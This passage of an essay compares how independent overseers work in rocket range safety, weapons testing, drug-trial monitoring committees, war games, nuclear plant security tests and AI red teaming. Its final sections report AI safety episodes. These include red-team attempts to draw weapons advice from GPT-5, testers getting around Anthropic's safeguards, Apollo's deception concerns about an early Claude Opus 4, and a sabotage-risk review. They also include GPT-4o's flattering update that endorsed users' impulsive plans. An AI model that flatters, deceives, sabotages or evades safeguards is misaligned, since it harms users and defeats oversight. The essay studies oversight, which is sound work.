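This arrangement suits a danger that instruments can measure continuously, such as a rocket's position and speed. It works less well when engineers don't yet understand how something might fail. During Starliner's approach to the station, the existing flight rules would have been a poor guide, and Isaacman praised the crew and controllers for challenging them. Nobody had agreed in advance how many thruster failures would rule out bringing the crew home in the capsule. NASA could have set such a limit before launch, when there was less pressure to defend the capsule, and let an independent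 group change it if new evidence justified it.

Range safety doesn't remove every conflict of interest. It protects the public but does little for astronauts, whose safety remains the programme's responsibility. The government that runs the range also wants satellites in orbit, so its limits could become looser over time even if each officer follows them faithfully. Many rockets now carry a computer that applies the limits without waiting for a human, as SpaceX's Falcon 9 has since 2017. Career pressure can't affect the computer's decision, but the company that builds the rocket also builds and installs much of the safety system, so outsiders have to check the work. When SpaceX's first full Starship test went out of control in April 2023, the automatic system correctly fired its explosives, but they were too weak to destroy the rocket quickly, and it took about 40 seconds to break up.

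### The Pentagon's independent test office

The American military has a similar conflict when it buys weapons. The officers who run a programme want the weapon to pass its tests, because a failure could delay their budget or end the project. Congress responded in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

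Two sections of federal law, 10 U.S.C. 139 and 4171, give the office its independence. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must explain any removal to Congress. The director reports to the defence secretary personally, without needing anyone else's approval, and has no responsibility for the earlier testing that helps engineers develop the weapon. A major programme can't begin realistic testing until the director approves the plan, and can't move beyond limited early production until the testing is complete and the director has reported the results to the secretary and Congress.

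This separates the person who judges the weapon from the people who buy it, and prevents a programme's staff from designing an easy test for their own weapon. But the director has much less power over a live test than a range safety officer. The office mainly judges whether a weapon is effective, suitable for use and able to survive combat, and the armed services still run the tests. The secretary can also buy a weapon despite a damning report, though the law makes it hard to do so without Congress finding out.

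The office also depends on the secretary for its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own test agencies, so some duplication is plausible. But those agencies answer to the services that want the weapons, and a smaller office can send fewer people to watch their tests.

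Hegseth's order didn't change the law. The director still has to approve the plans and report the results, but has 46 people to cover the military's major weapons programmes. Congress specified whom the director reports to and what the director must see, but it didn't set a minimum number of staff. The head of the department that buys the weapons could therefore halve the office without changing its formal independence.

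## How do clinical trials keep the decision to stop away from the sponsor?

A drug company controls a trial of its own product much as the defence secretary controls the Pentagon's test office. The company is the *sponsor*, meaning it pays for the trial and benefits if it succeeds, and it may lose years of work if the trial stops. The doctors who run the trial may also have built their reputations on the treatment.

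In 1967 an outside group advising the US National Institutes of Health recommended that people outside a trial monitor its results. It reasoned that someone had to check for harm during the trial, but that people closely involved might not be fully objective. Many large trials now have a *data monitoring committee*, an outside group that sees the interim results and advises whether to continue.

### From appointment to advice

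The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale, sets out the usual arrangement in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). In a typical trial, chance decides whether each patient gets the new drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know which. The committee works like this:

1. **Appointment.** The sponsor, or a steering committee it has set up, picks at least three members. Most are doctors in the relevant field, and at least one is a statistician. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial shouldn't serve. The sponsor pays the members for their time and expenses.
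2. **Charter.** The sponsor and the committee agree on written rules, ideally before the first patient joins. These cover when the committee meets, who sees which data and how to check members for conflicts of interest. The two sides also agree on how much evidence would justify stopping early.
3. **Interim reports.** A statistician who isn't running the trial matches patients' outcomes to their treatments and prepares an open report and a closed one.
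4. **Open session.** The sponsor and investigators can attend. They discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data, using combined figures that don't reveal which group is doing better.
5. **Closed session.** Everyone leaves except the members and the statistician. They compare deaths, side effects and benefits between the groups.
6. **Recommendation.** The committee usually advises the sponsor to continue as planned. It can also advise a lower dose, a warning to patients, a pause in enrolment or an end to the trial. It gives the sponsor only as much data as it needs to decide.

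The sponsor then decides what to do.

This arrangement divides two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer between the committee and the sponsor. The committee knows which group is doing worse but has to leave stopping the trial to the sponsor, which doesn't know the results. A sponsor that wants to carry on after a warning has to reject written advice from people who have seen evidence it hasn't. At the AI company, by contrast, the same engineer reads the log, controls the stop button and wants the test's result.

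### Why the sponsor and the doctors stay blind

Suppose a trial counts heart attacks and deaths together as its main outcome. Halfway through, patients on the new drug have had fewer heart attacks than the control group but just as many deaths. A sponsor who knew this could propose counting only heart attacks, and could probably find a plausible scientific reason. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the interim results had prompted the change. The FDA warns that the resulting bias may be impossible to measure or correct.

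A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can make the same change without raising that suspicion, for example in response to new findings from another trial. Staying blind therefore helps the sponsor too.

The doctors in the trial could also distort it unintentionally. If they knew that patients on the new drug were doing badly, they might stop enrolling their frailest patients or watch some participants more closely than others. According to the FDA, even one person at the company who knows the results could reveal them through a facial expression.

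Blinding guards against motivated reasoning more thoroughly than a warning about bias does. In Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiment, students judged the evidence more impartially when they read it before learning which side they were on. In a blinded trial, the people with a stake don't see the evidence until the trial is over.

The statistician is a weak point in this scheme. The trial's main statistician knows the study best and has traditionally prepared the interim reports, but may then join meetings about changing the trial, knowing from the interim results which change would make the drug look better. The FDA prefers a statistician from outside the company who has no part in such decisions. It acknowledges that the older arrangement has mostly worked well, and that an outside statistician paid by the sponsor may feel some of the same pressure.

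The FDA recommends that the committee know which group is getting the new drug, though some people argue that it should be blind too and see only "Group A" and "Group B". The FDA's reason is that a committee should usually stop a trial on weaker evidence when the drug looks harmful than when it looks helpful, and members can't apply that rule without knowing which group is which.

### How big a difference should stop a trial?

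The more often a committee checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to mistake chance for a real difference. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. If a committee applied that standard at each of five checks and stopped at the first positive result, the overall risk would rise to about 14%.

A *stopping boundary* prevents this by demanding more evidence at each look. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one widely used version in 1979, which is very strict early on and relaxes as the data build up. It uses a z-score, which measures how large a difference is compared with what chance would typically produce. When two groups are the same size and deaths are fairly rare, the score is roughly

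z = (deaths in one group − deaths in the other) / √(total deaths)

Suppose a trial will end after 400 deaths, and the committee looks at the results after every 80. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the O'Brien-Fleming limits are:

| Look | Total deaths | z needed to stop | Smallest split that reaches it | Chance of a gap at the limit if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4.56 | 61 to 19 | 1 in 200,000 |
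| 2 | 160 | 3.23 | 101 to 59 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 240 | 2.63 | 141 to 99 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 320 | 2.28 | 181 to 139 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.04 | 221 to 179 | 1 in 24 |

In this example, the limits in effect stop the trial when one group has at least 42 more deaths than the other. That gap is overwhelming evidence after 80 deaths but only just convincing after 400. The final limit of 2.04 is close to the 1.96 that a trial with a single analysis would use, so the early analyses make it only slightly harder for the sponsor to show an effect at the end.

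These limits make it hard to stop a trial early for benefit, which protects future patients from a drug that only looked effective by chance. They may be too strict when the drug appears to be causing harm. At the first look, 55 deaths on the drug and 25 on placebo wouldn't reach the limit, yet few people would want to join a trial with those results.

The committee can set a lower limit for harm. Another common boundary, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, requires a z of about 2.41 at every look. With it, the committee would act on a split of 51 to 29 deaths at the first look, but would need a gap of 50 deaths instead of 42 by the last. The threshold formula supports a lower limit for harm because a missed danger does more damage than a needless stop.

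Sponsors and committees set these boundaries in advance, as range safety analysts do for a launch, but the boundaries don't make the decision automatic. The FDA expects committees to use their judgement, since a drug might cross the boundary for benefit just as a new side effect appears. Committees can also recommend ending a trial for *futility*, when the drug is very unlikely to show a benefit even if the trial runs to the end.

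### The heart drugs that killed patients

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so these doctors assumed that suppressing the beats would save lives, although no trial had shown that it did. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested three of the drugs against placebos.

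*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the monitoring board changed the investigators' statistical plan before the trial began. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. The board demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory limit for harm, though its members didn't expect to need that limit.

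The board first saw results in September 1988, with the groups labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial, so the board decided not to ask which group was which and planned to meet again in six months.

In hindsight, those figures had crossed the board's limit for harm, which was less strict at that stage than an O'Brien-Fleming limit would have been. But some clinics had been slow to report deaths. With the late reports added, the count was 10 to 22, which wouldn't have crossed the limit. By the formula above, the late reports lower z from 3.4 to 2.1. If the board had stopped the trial in September, they would have weakened its evidence just as it was trying to persuade doctors to change their practice.

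The trial's coordinating centre kept checking the data every month, and in late January 1989 it told the agency that the gap had become more extreme. The board held a conference call on 2 March and learned which group was taking the drugs and which was taking placebo. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. In mid-April it met to review the results. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 33 patients on the drugs had died suddenly, compared with 9 on placebo. Deaths from any cause numbered 56 and 22. The board recommended dropping both drugs, when only 15% of the expected deaths had occurred.

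The news came as a shock. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by the cardiologist Maloney (1989), reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs. Maloney wrote that advertisements in medical journals had minimised the risk that the drugs would cause dangerous heart rhythms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that the philosopher Bennett Holman has gone further and called the whole episode a case of massive sponsorship bias. If Holman is right, the companies' financial interests helped create the belief that made a limit for harm seem unnecessary.

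The board let the third drug, moricizine, continue in a redesigned trial that also compared it with a placebo during patients' first two weeks. By April 1991 there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo. The board voted to continue for three more months. At the end of that period the count was 15 to 3, and the board recommended stopping.

The board's caution put patients at further risk, because they went on taking encainide and flecainide for about 11 weeks after the January warning. DeMets and Friedman defend waiting for convincing evidence. They argue that if a trial stops before then, doctors may keep prescribing the drug, and more people may die outside the trial than continuing it would have harmed. This argument is strongest when a treatment is already widely used, and it would do little to justify continuing a trial of a drug that nobody else was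 taking.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is strong evidence that someone should look for harm even when experts expect none. It is weaker evidence that a monitoring board can restrain a company, because the trial's sponsor was a government agency with no drug to sell. Agency staff also saw the unblinded results about two weeks before the board did, a practice the FDA's later guidance discourages.

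Even when a trial is stopped for good reason, doctors can apply its findings too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the drugs harmed the patients in CAST, whose overall risk of death rose about 2.5-fold, but argues that doctors wrongly extended the finding to people with quite different heart conditions.

### Who is independent enough to serve?

The FDA acknowledges that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", because the sponsor usually chooses the members, defines their task and pays them. It recommends that members have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. It also warns about intellectual conflicts of interest. For example, even a cardiologist who owns no shares in the manufacturer might find it hard to see that a drug is killing people after arguing for years that it saves lives.

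In 2024 the FDA published a draft revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). It responds to changes in how sponsors use committees, which now oversee smaller trials, rare diseases, some early trials and sometimes a drug's whole development programme. The main differences that bear on independence are:

| | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members' financial ties | No continuing ties to the sponsor, apart from committee pay | The same, and none to its direct competitors |
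| Strong views on the treatment | May make someone a poor choice | Usually make someone unsuitable, and sponsors should vet for them |
| Statistician who prepares interim results | Preferably outside the company | Best if independent of both the company and the committee |
| Early trials | Rarely need a committee | Notes that some now use one for serious diseases |

In July 2026, the FDA's website described the draft as neither final nor in effect, and in early September the FDA still listed the 2006 version as final. Neither version is binding. FDA rules require a committee only for trials in emergency settings where researchers may treat patients without their consent. Industry groups have asked for changes to the draft. The medical device association AdvaMed, for example, complained that it was mainly about drugs, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

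Strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave a committee with nobody who understands the disease, because in a small field most experts have worked with the company, a competitor or one of the investigators. In both versions of its guidance, the FDA warns that too narrow a definition of independence may exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. NASA had a related problem with Starliner, where its independent engineers lacked the knowledge to challenge Boeing.

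Under the FDA's approach, insiders share what they know in the open session and then leave. This works for facts about the trial, such as a faulty blood test at one clinic. It doesn't help if the remaining members can't recognise an unusual side effect. A sponsor could also fill the clinical seats with people who have modest ties to the industry and choose a chair and statistician with none.

### Vioxx and the chairman's shares

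Merck's VIGOR trial shows how a monitoring committee worked in a commercial setting. In 1999 the company enrolled about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx cut these problems by about half, but the patients taking it had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen.

The monitoring committee saw the problem while the trial was running. NPR reported, citing documents from later lawsuits, that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems by 1 November 1999, compared with 41 on naproxen. The rough formula above gives a z of about 3.5, which would cross every O'Brien-Fleming limit in the table except the first. The committee voted to continue but asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart results.

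The same documents showed that the committee's chairman and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock. Around the time the trial ended, he also agreed to consult for the company at $5,000 a day. Under the FDA's later guidance, either tie would have counted against appointing him. The statistician who presented the unblinded results worked for Merck.

Nobody has shown that these ties changed the committee's advice, and there was a reasonable case for continuing. The counts of 79 and 41 combined several kinds of event, and a committee that makes many comparisons will find some large gaps by chance. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does, so the gap didn't prove that Vioxx was dangerous. An independent committee might have accepted the same argument, but because the chairman had a stake, outsiders can't be confident that he weighed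 it neutrally.

The published results caused a separate dispute in 2005, when the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* issued an expression of concern because the trial's report had left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. The researchers replied that the heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date they had set in advance. The cut-off for heart problems was about a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, and the editors thought this difference had made the results misleading.

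A later trial settled the main scientific question by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes or related events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. In September 2004 the trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it. Merck followed the advice and also withdrew Vioxx worldwide, at enormous cost, though by then ignoring the board would have been very hard to justify.

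### When a stopping rule depends on the researchers

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with medicine and a strict diet. In September 1999 he joined an early gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial was testing safety and wasn't expected to cure him. Researchers infused a modified cold virus into his liver, and he died four days later from a severe immune reaction.

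James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo and owned a large share of it. Genovo helped fund the institute in return for rights to its discoveries, and the university also held shares in the company. Wilson was one of the trial's leaders, though he didn't treat the patients himself.

The trial had a stopping rule based on the severity of patients' side effects. The US Justice Department alleged that earlier patients had suffered reactions that should have ended the trial, and that the researchers had misreported them to regulators. It also alleged that the consent process hadn't disclosed all the expected risks. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania and a partner hospital in Washington agreed to pay just over $500,000 each. They admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that they had acted lawfully.

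The financial interests are well established, but no one has established that they affected the trial, and Wilson denied that money had influenced the work. Even without Genovo, the researchers stood to gain credit for a major medical advance. A simpler reason not to rely on them to apply the rule is that they had to decide whether a side effect was serious enough to stop their own trial.

An independent committee could have made that judgement, but early trials usually don't have one. They are small, and often every participant receives the treatment, so there are no group assignments to keep secret. The FDA says sponsors may want to consider a committee for an early trial when an investigator is also the product's manufacturer or the trial's sponsor, because that person may have strong financial or intellectual incentives.

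### When the patient's doctor runs the study

Dan Markingson's psychiatrist had a conflict that a committee would have struggled to detect. In November 2003, doctors at the University of Minnesota's hospital judged Markingson, then 26, to be psychotic and dangerous. His psychiatrist supported committing him to a state institution, but a court allowed him to avoid commitment if he followed his doctors' treatment plan. He then agreed to join a study of three antipsychotic drugs. The same psychiatrist was running the study at the university, and AstraZeneca, which made one of the drugs, was paying for it.

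Over the following months Markingson's mother, Mary Weiss, repeatedly warned the study team that he was getting worse and tried to have him taken out of the study. He stayed in it and died by suicide in May 2004.

The psychiatrist was both Markingson's doctor and the study's leader. He had to decide whether Markingson would be better off with different treatment, but he also needed patients to stay because each one who left the trial left the study with less data. AstraZeneca also paid the university about $15,000 for each participant who completed the study. Markingson had a reason not to object, since he could have been committed if he rejected his treatment plan.

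An FDA inspection in 2005 found no violations that contributed to the death, and for years the university pointed to this and other reviews in its defence. In 2015 Minnesota's legislative auditor found serious ethical problems and numerous conflicts of interest, and criticised university leaders for misleading statements about the earlier reviews. But the auditor couldn't determine whether taking part in the study had caused the suicide. The university then suspended enrolment in its psychiatric drug trials.

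Data monitoring committees compare groups of patients, usually a few times a year, so they can easily miss one patient's decline. The FDA notes that these committees don't usually review every serious side effect in detail, and it leaves that job to the sponsor. Markingson needed a psychiatrist outside the study who could see him regularly and withdraw him. That psychiatrist would have had nothing to lose by withdrawing him, though they would have known less about the trial.

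### When the sponsor disagrees

The FDA says it will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor whether to accept a committee's advice to stop. But a sponsor that rejects a safety warning still takes a risk. If the committee reports that serious, unexpected side effects are more common among patients on the drug, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report them to the FDA. The ethics boards that approved the trial at each hospital can also act on the committee's recommendation if they learn of it. If patients later die, the written advice will be powerful evidence against the sponsor.

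Neither version of the guidance gives a figure for how often sponsors overrule their committees. One would be hard to calculate, because committees keep the minutes of their closed sessions confidential during the trial and sponsors don't have to publish every recommendation. A low figure also wouldn't prove that committees are independent, because members whom the sponsor chose and who hope to serve again might avoid giving advice it would reject.

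In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in its American trial. The trial's monitoring board, which a US government institute had set up, wrote to the company and to government officials that the figure relied on outdated and unusually favourable data. The institute made the board's concern public within a day of the announcement, and two days later AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The dispute was about a press release, not about stopping the trial, but the board could challenge the company's account because it could go directly to the government.

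## Can a red team be honest when the organisation it tests sets the rules?

AstraZeneca's monitoring board could take its objection to the government. A *red team*, a group that attacks a system or plan to find its weaknesses, often reports only to the organisation that asked for the attack.

The engineer at the AI company could have used one. If a red team had spent Tuesday trying to get out of the practice network, the engineer might have known on Thursday whether the strange address lay inside it. People who build something tend to check that it works as they planned, while an attacker looks for what they didn't plan for. But the team needs permission to attack, and the client who gives it usually controls four things:

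| What the client controls | A good reason to limit it | How a limit could hide a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what the team may attack, and for how long | An attack on the payroll system would disrupt the company | The client leaves out the connection its staff already worry about |
| Rules of engagement: which methods the team may use | The team mustn't damage live systems | The client bans the trick a real attacker would try first |
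| Referee: who decides whether an attack worked | The judge has to understand the system | The judge dismisses a break-in as a quirk of the test |
| Report: who writes, edits and reads the findings | Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers | The client plays down a serious finding, or keeps it from people who could act on it |

A client can mislead outsiders without lying about any result. If it rules the one doubtful connection out of scope, it can truthfully announce that its network withstood five days of attack. Each limit has a respectable purpose, so outsiders will struggle to show that the client set it for a different reason.

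### The war game that started again

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge 2002 to test its concept of "rapid decisive operations". Myers (2002) explains in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that a better-informed headquarters, using diplomatic and economic pressure as well as weapons, was supposed to be able to defeat a determined enemy quickly. The exercise cost $250 million and combined 13,500 people with computer-simulated forces.

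The command was testing its own concepts. Major General Dean Cash told reporters that his directorate had developed them and designed the experiment. A control group working for the command refereed it.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the enemy force, called Red, against the American force, called Blue. Blue had issued an ultimatum and moved ships into the Gulf, so Van Riper attacked first, from the air and the sea. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the simulated hits and judged that Blue had lost several ships, including major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the control group had worked backwards from the number of ships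 Blue needed to carry on.

He also described how the controllers restricted Red or steered the fighting:

- At night, Red's ground forces couldn't start a fight. By 29 July, the rules allowed Blue's to do so.
- From that day, the exercise director sent orders to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing him. One message had Red's air-defence radars switch on and absorb Blue's strikes.
- The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons, saying this didn't fit the character of its fictional commander. The senior adviser to Blue later took control of where Red kept them.
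- When Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack four islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them.
- When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, the controllers supplied his location every day until a planned raid killed him.

Van Riper concluded that Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win. He thought the command could present the exercise as training, but not as evidence that its concepts worked.

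General William Kernan, the head of the command, answered him at a briefing that September, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan agreed that Red had sunk the fleet but said the simulation had treated Blue unfairly. The real ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the computer moved the simulated ships to match, which put them within easy reach of Red. The command had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

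These are good reasons to doubt that a real fleet would have fared so badly. Van Riper's report deals with a different fault, which left Blue unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit from those missiles, Blue's losses fell by just one ship, but that correction doesn't account for the fleet's position close to shore.

Kernan had a practical reason for banning chemical weapons too. Commanders in a real war would have waited for the contamination to clear, but he had the transport planes for only 36 hours. Van Riper remembered hearing a different explanation, though both could be true.

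General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart. According to *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a critical account on a personal blog, he argued that reviving a force killed at the start gave the command 13 more days of experiment. This is a strong defence of the training, because thousands of troops had arrived to practise landings and try out new communications, and sending them home would have wasted the trip. CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002) reports that Pace also told reporters he "absolutely" believed nobody had rigged the exercise.

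However, having a good reason to revive the fleet doesn't justify counting what happened afterwards as a victory for the concept. If the controllers give Blue the enemy commander's location, the raid can show that Blue's staff know how to plan a raid, but not that they could have found him.

The command did learn from the red team, and it admitted some failures. Kernan said that two of its four main concepts weren't ready to go forward, and Cash said the new intelligence method had failed to warn Blue's staff of the attack. The command's public summary was more favourable. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", and Myers, who worked for the command, wrote that most participants judged it a success.

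Van Riper's report, which gave the other side in full, was secret. The Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after a journalist requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

### When one company supplied the guards and the attackers

Joint Forces Command held all four controls. In American nuclear security, a regulator held most of them, but the mock attackers had a conflict of interest.

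The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, tests their guards with mock commando raids in which attackers try to reach equipment that protects the reactor. Before 2001 the attackers sometimes came from the guard force of the plant they were attacking. After 11 September the NRC wanted a more skilled attacking force, and in December 2003 its commissioners decided to let the industry provide it. A 2006 report by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program*, found that staff had given the commissioners five options but left out an offer from the Department of Energy to supply the attackers.

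In June 2004 the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the plants. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC's chairman that this was "a blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut's attackers could make its guards look better by going easy on them, and an NRC manager wondered whether they might also do so by attacking more aggressively at plants that competitors guarded.

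In response, the institute promised that the manager of the attackers would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its guard business. It also promised that Wackenhut would recruit attackers from plants that its competitors guarded, and that nobody would attack their own plant. The NRC told the watchdog group that separating the two functions would make the attackers independent of the guards.

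The Inspector General was less sure. The promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them. The institute could check who was on each team, but it had to take the chief executive's word about whom the manager answered to. Even if that promise held, the manager would ultimately report to someone who wanted both businesses to do well. In March 2006 the manager, who knew how the tests worked, moved to a different job in Wackenhut's operations.

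Still, the investigators thought the company had taken reasonable steps. They watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked a plan. Three exercises can't rule out an occasional leak, but the NRC had also kept powers that would make cheating harder. It chose the targets, approved the attack plans, had contractors follow the attackers during the raid, and decided the result. A Wackenhut team that held back would have had to do so in front of people who knew its plan.

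The industry's influence over the scope of the tests may have mattered more. The NRC defines the attack that plants must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers and their weapons, so even an honest red team can't show that a plant is vulnerable to a weapon the NRC has left out. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), from the agency that audits the US government for Congress, describes how NRC staff removed certain weapons from a draft after the industry objected, partly to the cost of defending against them. NRC officials said they had analysed the intelligence further. The auditors replied that the intelligence hadn't changed, and that the NRC appeared to have based its definition of the threat on what the industry considered affordable.

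The auditors also found problems with the referees and with secrecy. Plants supplied the referees, called *controllers*, who watched each participant and helped decide who had shot whom, and one plant used volunteers with no security background. In another case, an employee walking round a site for a safety check made gestures that may have shown the guards where the attack was heading.

The NRC changed its procedures for safety checks. It also told its threat analysts to finish their proposals before discussing them with the industry, though GAO wanted a separate office to handle those discussions. It gave the institute's project manager the exercise schedule three months at a time instead of six. A 2005 law required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the exercises, but left the agency to decide how.

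### On whose terms do AI red teams work?

An AI red team tries to make a model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies use their own employees, invited experts, government institutes and contractors for this work. In 2025, Anthropic's in-house Frontier Red Team was part of its policy division, separate from the people who train its models, according to Fortune. That gives the team some distance from the release schedule, but the company still hires, pays and promotes the team's members.

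*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how the company works with outside testers. OpenAI decides which risks to examine, picks people with the right expertise, chooses which versions of the model they see, and writes their instructions. It then turns what they find into further tests. The company therefore sets much of the scope and the rules. Somebody has to make these choices, and the developer knows best where a new model differs from the last one, but it won't invite experts on a risk it hasn't thought of.

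In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers. Testers had to apply or be on a list of people OpenAI trusted, and a confidentiality agreement covered everything they found. Secrecy makes sense for a method of extracting weapons advice, but it also prevents the public from learning from the testers how close anyone came to succeeding.

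Time also limits what a red team can test. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had sped up the work and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

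If a flaw takes a team 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day, a team with six months will find it about 95% of the time and a team with one week about 11% of the time. Automation could greatly improve the one-week team's chances for flaws that somebody already knows how to look for, but it is likely to help less with a new kind of flaw.

Testers may also need the company's permission to publish. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Because METR had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that it had already left out details it expected OpenAI to object to. Those details may have been harmless trade secrets, but readers can't check.

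The company being tested usually decides whether a finding blocks release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic kept training the model, concluded that the final version was much better, and released it in May 2025. It also published Apollo's advice, though it could have withheld it. The example is somewhat encouraging, but Anthropic itself judged whether its changes had answered the objection.

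### Why test from the inside?

Inside teams can see much more than outside teams. They can study a model during training, attack a version with its safeguards removed, and ask the person who built a filter how it works. An outside team that has only the public product may spend a week discovering something that an employee could have explained in a short conversation. Inside teams can also test every new version, while an outside team may finish its report after the company has replaced the version it tested.

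Outsiders can get some of this access without becoming employees. Anthropic gave British and American government testers versions of its models without the usual protections, along with details of how its safeguards worked. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the testers had found ways around the safeguards, one of which led it to redesign part of the system. American government testers also found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. So part of an inside team's advantage comes from the access the company gives it rather than from being employed there.

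The first argument against relying on insiders is that pay, promotion, deadlines and loyalty to colleagues give an engineer a stake in the result. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that commercial pressure leads companies to design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, rather than to find as many failures as possible. They infer this from incentives and from other industries, and don't show that any particular company has done it.

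Inside red teams can miss failures whatever their members' motives, so paying them differently wouldn't solve the problem. The teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who tend to think of failures that would happen to people like themselves. A security researcher may immediately recognise a reply as manipulative when a child would take it as friendly.

Insiders can disagree with their employer in public if it lets them. In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, with separate reviews by METR and one of Anthropic's own teams. Both reviewers accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Readers could compare the two reviews, whereas they couldn't read Van Riper's report for 22 years. Outsiders still catch things that a company has missed. In 2026 outside researchers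 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Finding a flaw and having the power to act on it

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests and the reactions of users in a small trial looked good, so OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and later said that launching it had been the wrong decision.

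The testers had noticed a problem, but they could not stop the launch. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it was weighing a few people's unease against measurements that were all positive. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is hard to measure.

Giving every tester a veto would go too far, because a good red team nearly always finds something. If any finding could stop a release, a company would have a strong reason to invite testers who find less. Somebody has to decide which flaws are serious enough to stop a release, and the same stakes that could bias the engineer's decision could bias this one.

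The NRC's inspectors had more power than OpenAI's testers. At one plant where GAO watched the exercises, mock attackers got inside the protected area in all three raids and seemed to reach their targets in two. Faulty laser equipment and poorly trained controllers left the result in doubt, which would have given the plant's owner an excuse to dispute it. The NRC ordered more security equipment anyway, and its inspectors stayed until the plant had installed it. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the guards then defended the plant successfully in a second test. The mock attackers couldn't have ordered any of that, but the agency that licensed the plant was running the exercise.

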